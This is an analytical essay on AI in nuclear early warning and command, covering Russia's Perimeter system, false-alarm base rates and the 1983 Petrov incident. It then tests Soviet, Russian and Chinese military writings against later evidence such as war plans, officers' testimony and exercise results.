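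In an article from about 2019, Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at the Russian Academy of Sciences, described what AI might do in that process. He distinguished software that supports decisions from software that steers a weapon. In the missile warning system, AI would assess the threat and predict the damage, so that commanders could understand how large an attack was, where it came from and what the enemy might intend. If they prepared to retaliate, AI would help them move forces out of danger and plan the strike.

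Estimating intentions is much harder than the other tasks. Engineers can check a radar's measurement of a missile's path against test launches, but they have no recordings of real nuclear attacks from which a program could learn how an enemy behaves before attacking.

Stefanovich wrote that elements of AI were already supporting decisions about Russia's strategic nuclear forces. But the official encyclopaedia of the Strategic Missile Forces, which he quotes, defines military AI broadly enough to include rule-based expert systems, so his statement doesn't show that machine learning was supporting those decisions. The one neural network he describes predicts how long missile components will last, and its developers had run a full-scale experiment with it only on air conditioning.

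His main worry was that officers would still assess the situation, decide and fire, but might come to form their views entirely from a machine's conclusions. He thought this much more threatening, and added that an enemy could interfere with the systems that supply the data. Chinese authors fear the same kind of interference.

In 2014 Russia's Strategic Missile Forces announced that armed robots would help guard several of their missile bases. These robots cannot launch missiles, but if one fired by mistake during a crisis, the base's commander might think a sabotage attack had begun.

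### How Perimeter is reported to work

The Soviet Union put Perimeter into service in 1985, so that it could retaliate even if a first strike killed its leaders. Western writers often call it the "Dead Hand". In 2011 the commander of the Strategic Missile Forces, Sergei Karakaev, confirmed in a newspaper interview that Perimeter existed, was on duty and could pass on a launch order when other links failed. The rest of the sequence is known only from former officials, above all Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on the system and whose account David Hoffman tells in *The Dead Hand* (2009). In outline, it runs as follows:

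1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on. In peacetime it is dormant.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on the country's territory, such as shocks in the ground, flashes and radiation.
3. The system checks whether it still has contact with the General Staff. If it does, it leaves the decision to the people there.
4. If there have been explosions and the General Staff is silent, the authority to launch passes to a small duty crew in a deep bunker.
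5. The crew launches command rockets, which fly over the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

People act at the first and last steps, and the machine determines whether the conditions in between are met. According to Hoffman, Soviet designers also considered a version with no crew, but the leadership rejected it. Stefanovich agrees that a human always remains in the chain and calls a fully autonomous launch a theoretical possibility.

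On this account Perimeter follows fixed rules, like the older automated command systems, and is not AI in the modern sense. The conditions in those rules can still all be met without an enemy strike, for example if one nuclear explosion, from an accident or a terrorist's bomb, also cuts the cables to the General Staff during a crisis. Nobody outside Russia knows whether engineers have since added software that learns. If they used it to recognise explosions, the written rules would stay the same, but the step that checks for explosions would be much harder to inspect.

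Yarynich thought Perimeter made war less likely. A leader with a doubtful warning and ten minutes to respond may fire because he fears he will soon be unable to. With Perimeter switched on, he can wait, knowing that a real attack will still be answered. The argument is good as long as the leader trusts the system. But the crew in the bunker would have the least information of anyone. They would know that the sensors had registered explosions and that headquarters did not answer, but they could not ask anyone what had happened.

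Perimeter also complicates the rule that the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons, because it is designed for a situation in which he may be dead. The system is compatible with the rule only if switching it on counts as his decision. He would then be deciding before the attack, much as an officer "controls" a drone by setting its search area before launch.

Stefanovich considered full automation of a retaliatory strike technically feasible. He thought that handing authority to machines might return to the agenda if strategic stability deteriorated quickly. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026 (Croucher 2026, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*). Its expiry is the kind of deterioration he described, but it is not evidence that Russia has changed Perimeter.

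### The steps before the decision

Software can carry out most of the steps that lead to a launch order, and the Lima sentence covers only one part of that process.

| Step | What software might do | Does the Lima sentence cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Classify a flash or a radar track as a missile | No |
| Assessment | Estimate the number, origin and targets of the missiles | No |
| Options | Propose and rank responses | No |
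| Decision | Nothing, if the leaders keep their word | Yes |
| Execution | Pass on the order and assign targets | Unclear |

A president could obey the sentence and still make a catastrophic mistake. In a hypothetical naval blockade, a software fault causes a program that analyses satellite images to falsely report 40 missiles heading for the capital. The general on duty tells the president that the program detects 99 per cent of attacks. The president has eight minutes to decide and, fearing the loss of her own missiles, orders a strike.

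The figure of 99 per cent is true but misleading, because it doesn't measure how often the program raises false alarms. Suppose it raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and that even in such a crisis the daily chance of a real attack is one in 10,000. Over a million such days, there would be 100 attacks, and the program would detect 99 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 1,100 warnings, or 9 per cent, would be genuine. When the program warns of an attack, the president thinks one is almost certain, but a false alarm is about ten times more likely.

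An independent second sensor would help her a great deal. A ground radar that is equally accurate and fails for different reasons would confirm 98 of the 99 real attacks but only about one of the 1,000 false alarms, so a double warning would be right about 99 per cent of the time. But if the same program interprets both the satellite images and the radar signals, one fault can produce both warnings, and the second warning adds little or nothing.

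On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles and partly because a second source, ground radar, had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. Petrov could doubt the satellite report because he saw it separately from the radar data. He could not have compared them if a program had merged all the evidence into one statement, such as "attack, high confidence".

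Better software might also have recognised the sunlight and never raised the alarm, which is a fair reason to want AI in early warning. But it is hard to prove that the software is better. As with missile trials, showing that false alarms occur less than once every 1,000 days would take about 3,000 days, or more than eight years, without a false alarm, and a software update could make that record irrelevant.

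Governments could write a promise that covers these earlier steps. In a joint statement quoted by Yuan, France, the United Kingdom and the United States called for human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. "Informing" would include the satellite program in the example, so a person would have to examine the images before the general told the president that missiles were coming. The statement as Yuan quotes it doesn't specify how long that person should have or whether they need a second source.

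## Earlier military writings that could be checked against practice

Outsiders can't yet compare what Chinese and Russian officers write about AI with most of the orders their forces follow. They can make this kind of comparison for some older subjects, because a spy copied secret journals, an archive opened, or retired officers agreed to talk. The best-documented case is Soviet writing from the early 1960s about nuclear war.

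### The secret and the open Soviet texts

Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel, photographed thousands of pages of secret documents for American and British intelligence in 1961 and 1962. They included the Special Collection, a top-secret edition of *Military Thought* that started in 1960 and went only to army commanders and above. In its preface, which the CIA (1961) translated, the editors asked for sharp, controversial articles and said that senior officers could not easily express such ideas elsewhere. Each issue carried a note that the articles expressed only their authors' opinions, so even a top-secret article was not an order.

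The main argument was about Nikita Khrushchev's claim in January 1960 that missiles would decide a war within minutes and that the army, surface navy and tactical air force could shrink by a third. *Warsaw Pact Military Strategy* (Parkinson, 1965), written for the CIA, showed that officers endorsed his strategy in public and attacked it in the secret journal. General Kurochkin, for example, wrote there that ground forces would sometimes have the primary role. A foreigner who read only the open press in 1960 could easily have thought that officers who were obeying Khrushchev agreed with him.

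This did not last long. The critics' arguments began to appear in the open press in early 1961, and by April 1962 a CIA study based only on open texts described Soviet military opinion as seriously divided (CIA, 1962).

That July, in *Soviet Strategic Doctrine for the Start of War*, another CIA analyst, Halpern (1962), compared the secret articles with the open ones. He found that Khrushchev and the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, had already made most of the Soviet doctrine public in speeches.

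| Subject | Open texts | Secret journals |
|---|---|---|
| How a general war would start | Probably with a surprise nuclear attack | The same |
| How long it would last | Aim for a short war, prepare for a long one | The same, after much argument |
| Whether to strike first | Hints, then a denial | Officers argued for it |
| Number of Soviet missiles | Boasts | No figures |
| War plans | None | None |

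The largest difference was over striking first. In October 1961 Malinovsky spoke publicly of breaking up an aggressor's plans with a "timely and devastating blow". General Babadzhanyan had been much plainer in the Special Collection in January 1961, writing that if the enemy had decided on war and diplomacy had failed, Soviet forces should wreck the enemy's strike before it came. By July he was treating this as settled policy, and that month the official bulletin of the missile troops put enemy launch sites at the top of its target list. Halpern inferred from several texts that the Soviet Union had adopted a doctrine of pre-emption, though none stated it outright.

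The best-known open work of the period was *Military Strategy* (1962), edited by Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky. Some of its authors also wrote for the secret journal, the Special Collection. *Soviet Military Strategy* (1962) lists Gastilovich and Zavyalov among its authors, and both had articles in the journal's first issue.

A revised edition followed in 1963, and the CIA's *Some Observations on the Revised Edition of 'Military Strategy'* (1963) compared the two editions line by line. The second edition acknowledged a dispute over whether nuclear weapons would support a land war or largely replace it, which was also the main dispute in the secret journal. The passage on missile defence also changed slightly. In 1962 the authors thought an "insurmountable" missile defence was a realistic possibility, but a year later they wrote only of parrying enemy rockets.

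However, Sokolovsky's team misled their readers about pre-emption. Four of them wrote in the army newspaper in November 1963 that the Soviet Union had no pre-emptive strategy, which is hard to believe after Babadzhanyan's articles. The public hints had been clear enough for American analysts to suspect otherwise without the secret journal. Wolfe (1963), in *A postscript on the significance of the book "Soviet military strategy"*, thought that the team had written mainly to inform Soviet readers but also for propaganda. That may be why the book was a good guide to the subjects officers were arguing about but not to anything that would look aggressive abroad.

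### Gaps in the secret journal

The journal was secret but still incomplete. Khrushchev's boasts implied a large force of intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 1961. Bird and Bird's *CIA Analysis of the Warsaw Pact Forces* says Penkovskiy reported that the Soviet Union had deployed none, while other CIA accounts put the number at a handful. Western analysts learned how small the force was from Penkovskiy's reports and satellite photographs, not from an article in the journal.

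A decade later, Parkinson (1972) reported in *Penkovskiy's Legacy and Strategic Research* that the secret papers also contained no discussion of accidental or unauthorised use of Soviet nuclear weapons. Open publications did mention war by accident, as Halpern had noted, but that is a safer subject because the accident can be another country's. Parkinson suspected that the editors kept quiet about safeguards because describing them would also have revealed how ready the missile force was.

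In the same papers, writers asked for more computers and automation in command and missile firing because they wanted faster reactions and more reliable control. Their requests described the command problems they had at the time, which supports Bresnick's habit of reading Chinese authors' recommendations as criticism.

The secret journal was also useful for predicting weapons. In a 1961 article, Colonel General Poluboyarov set out detailed requirements for a light amphibious vehicle with a turret gun, an anti-tank missile, room for a squad and rear hatches. A vehicle that met all of them appeared in the Moscow parade of November 1967. Malinovsky had far more authority as minister, but the Soviet Union apparently never built the highly sophisticated tank he described.

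However, Parkinson chose his examples after seeing which weapons had appeared, and he did not count the failed predictions. The first five issues of the Special Collection alone contain 44 articles, so a few good matches were likely.

### A real war plan

In 2000 the historian Petr Luňák found the Czechoslovak army's 1964 war plan in a Prague archive. In *Planning for Nuclear War*, he explains that Czechoslovak officers drew it up on instructions from Moscow, which then approved it. The plan assumed that the West would start the war with a massive nuclear strike. Czechoslovak forces were then to attack through southern Germany, reach Langres and Besançon in eastern France on the seventh or eighth day, and head for Lyon.

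The plan has a large land army advancing through a nuclear war, which is much closer to the views of Khrushchev's critics than to his own. The secret debate had therefore given the CIA a fair idea of what the Soviet army was preparing to do. Exercises gave a better idea of where the advance would go. In December 1961, the Czechoslovak army had already practised reaching Besançon and Belfort by the seventh day.

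The exercises would have misled an observer on another point. In 1964 the Czechoslovak army's training directives added an initial non-nuclear phase of war, and a major Warsaw Pact exercise that summer began with one, but that year's war plan did not include this possibility. Even the plan was a poor guide to what the army could do, since Soviet leaders later doubted that the army could carry it out and reduced the territory it was to take.

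### What Soviet officers said afterwards

As the Soviet Union collapsed, American researchers working for the Pentagon began asking Soviet officers what they had intended. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull published the results in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (1995). The interviewees included Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the General Staff, and the generals Gelii Batenin and Vladimir Dvorkin, as well as civilian specialists and former American officials such as Harold Brown and Zbigniew Brzezinski. Colonel General Andrian Danilevich was among the most important witnesses because he had led the writing of the General Staff's secret guide to strategy. Hines interviewed him five times between December 1990 and December 1994, according to the National Security Archive's *Able Archer 83 Onsite Finding Aid* (2014).

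The testimony differed most from published doctrine on whether anyone could win a nuclear war. Soviet military writers claimed for years that socialism would prevail in one, but the officers described leaders who prepared to fight a nuclear war and expected it to be a catastrophe. National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* retells a general's account of a 1972 exercise in which briefers told Leonid Brezhnev that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 per cent of industry. When Brezhnev had to press a button, he trembled and asked his defence minister whether it was definitely only an exercise.

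Hines (1995), in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, compared such testimony with declassified American intelligence estimates. Many of the estimates took the Soviet missile build-up as a sign that Moscow wanted to be able to fight and win a war. Several witnesses instead said that the arms industry had enough political power to push through more missiles than the armed forces had asked for. Hines and his co-authors concluded that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how strongly American weapons deterred Soviet leaders.

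The witnesses confirmed some of what the CIA had read in the secret journal. They said that in the 1960s planners preferred to strike first if war seemed certain, and that in the 1970s they moved towards firing on warning of an attack. Halpern's 1962 inference was therefore sound when he made it but no longer held by 1980.

Testimony can also be unreliable. The men who gave it had served a defeated state and had reason to present themselves as cautious, and some were recalling events from 20 years earlier. They contradicted one another, for example on whether Perimeter could launch missiles without a human crew.

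A secret study from 1964 also fits poorly with the story of leaders who feared nuclear war. The Wilson Center's *Secret Plan for Nuclear War in Europe* summarises the study, in which General Ivashutin, the head of Soviet military intelligence, argued that the Soviet Union could prevail because the West was more vulnerable and Soviet air defences would stop enough of its missiles. He may have believed this, and the leaders may have become more fearful by 1972. But an officer writing in secret, with no need to impress foreigners, can still exaggerate because his superiors are reading and he has budgets to defend.

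### The "Gerasimov doctrine"

In February 2013 the weekly *Military-Industrial Courier* published an article by General Valery Gerasimov, the new chief of the Russian General Staff, based on a speech he gave to the Academy of Military Sciences. He argued that the line between war and peace was blurring, and that political, economic and other non-military means had often become more effective than weapons. His main examples were the Arab Spring uprisings and foreign intervention in Libya.

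A year later Russian soldiers without insignia seized Crimea. In July 2014 Mark Galeotti, a British specialist on Russia, posted an English translation of the article on his blog with his own comments. He called the post "The 'Gerasimov Doctrine' and Russian Non-Linear War", though he warned in it that this was not really a doctrine. Journalists, officials and some officers adopted the name without the warning. Many came to believe that Gerasimov had published Russia's plan for defeating the West with propaganda, subversion and deniable troops.

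Charles Bartles, an American analyst of Russian military science, corrected this in "Getting Gerasimov Right", a 2016 article in the US Army's *Military Review*. He explained that Gerasimov was describing how he thought the United States and its allies overthrew governments, and how the Russian armed forces should prepare for such threats. Russian chiefs of staff are expected to forecast the character of future war, and Gerasimov was addressing an academy that exists partly for that purpose. Galeotti apologised for the name in *Foreign Policy* in 2018, writing that he had wanted a snappy title and that there was no such doctrine.

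Gerasimov complained in the article that Russian understanding of indirect and asymmetric methods was superficial, and he asked military scholars to study them. This is evidence against the popular reading, because he would have had little need to ask if he already had a finished doctrine for such methods.

Gerasimov's article was a reasonable clue to what interested the General Staff, but a bad guide to how Russia would fight in general. It described covert special forces and troops posing as peacekeepers, and Russia then used disguised troops in Crimea, which made the mistaken reading seem partly right. An officer who studies a method in order to resist it may also copy it. But in February 2022, with Gerasimov still in his post, Russia invaded Ukraine with armoured columns, missiles and airborne troops.

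Readers had mistaken one officer's opinion for official policy, and a description of the enemy for a plan. They could have caught the second mistake by checking whose behaviour each paragraph described.

### The PLA's criticism of its own officers

Chinese military newspapers regularly publish criticism of the PLA. The best known is the "five incapables", a slogan from the mid-2010s about the inability of some commanders to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. Other slogans concern the "peace disease" of an army that has not fought for decades and the gap between its abilities and the demands of modern war.

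Dennis Blasko, a retired American lieutenant colonel who served as a military attaché in Beijing and Hong Kong, has long argued that foreigners should take this criticism seriously. In "The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts" (*War on the Rocks*, 2019), he pointed out that the criticism appears mainly in Chinese, for the PLA's own soldiers, and seldom in the material China produces for foreigners. Senior leaders and official newspapers have repeated the slogans for years. They are unlikely to be a campaign to deceive foreign analysts, since most of those analysts never read the articles and China usually wants its forces to look strong.

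The objection is that criticism meant for soldiers can still be propaganda. Xi Jinping has used the PLA's failings to justify reorganising it, tightening Party control and removing officers. A commander who repeats the slogan at a meeting shows that he follows the campaign, whether or not he thinks the slogan describes his colleagues. The vague wording also suits the campaign. "Some" commanders could mean one in 20 or most of them, and the slogan includes no test that an officer could pass to show it doesn't apply to him.

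These two views can both be true, because a leader can exploit a real weakness for political ends. Articles that report a result are more useful evidence. In 2014 the PLA sent seven brigades to the Zhurihe training base in Inner Mongolia to fight its permanent mock enemy, and Chinese media reported that six of them lost. The mock enemy knew the ground, and the organisers may have wanted to teach a hard lesson, so the defeats do not show how the brigades would perform in a war. But they are more embarrassing than a general slogan, because other officers could find out which units had lost.

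The PLA has fought no recent war, so nobody can check the "five incapables" the way historians could check Soviet theory against the Czechoslovak plan. A partial check is whether the PLA spends time and money on correcting the faults it admits. Blasko's case is strongest where criticism of commanders comes with longer command courses and exercises that commanders can lose, and much weaker where the same criticism appears only in the weeks after an officer's arrest.
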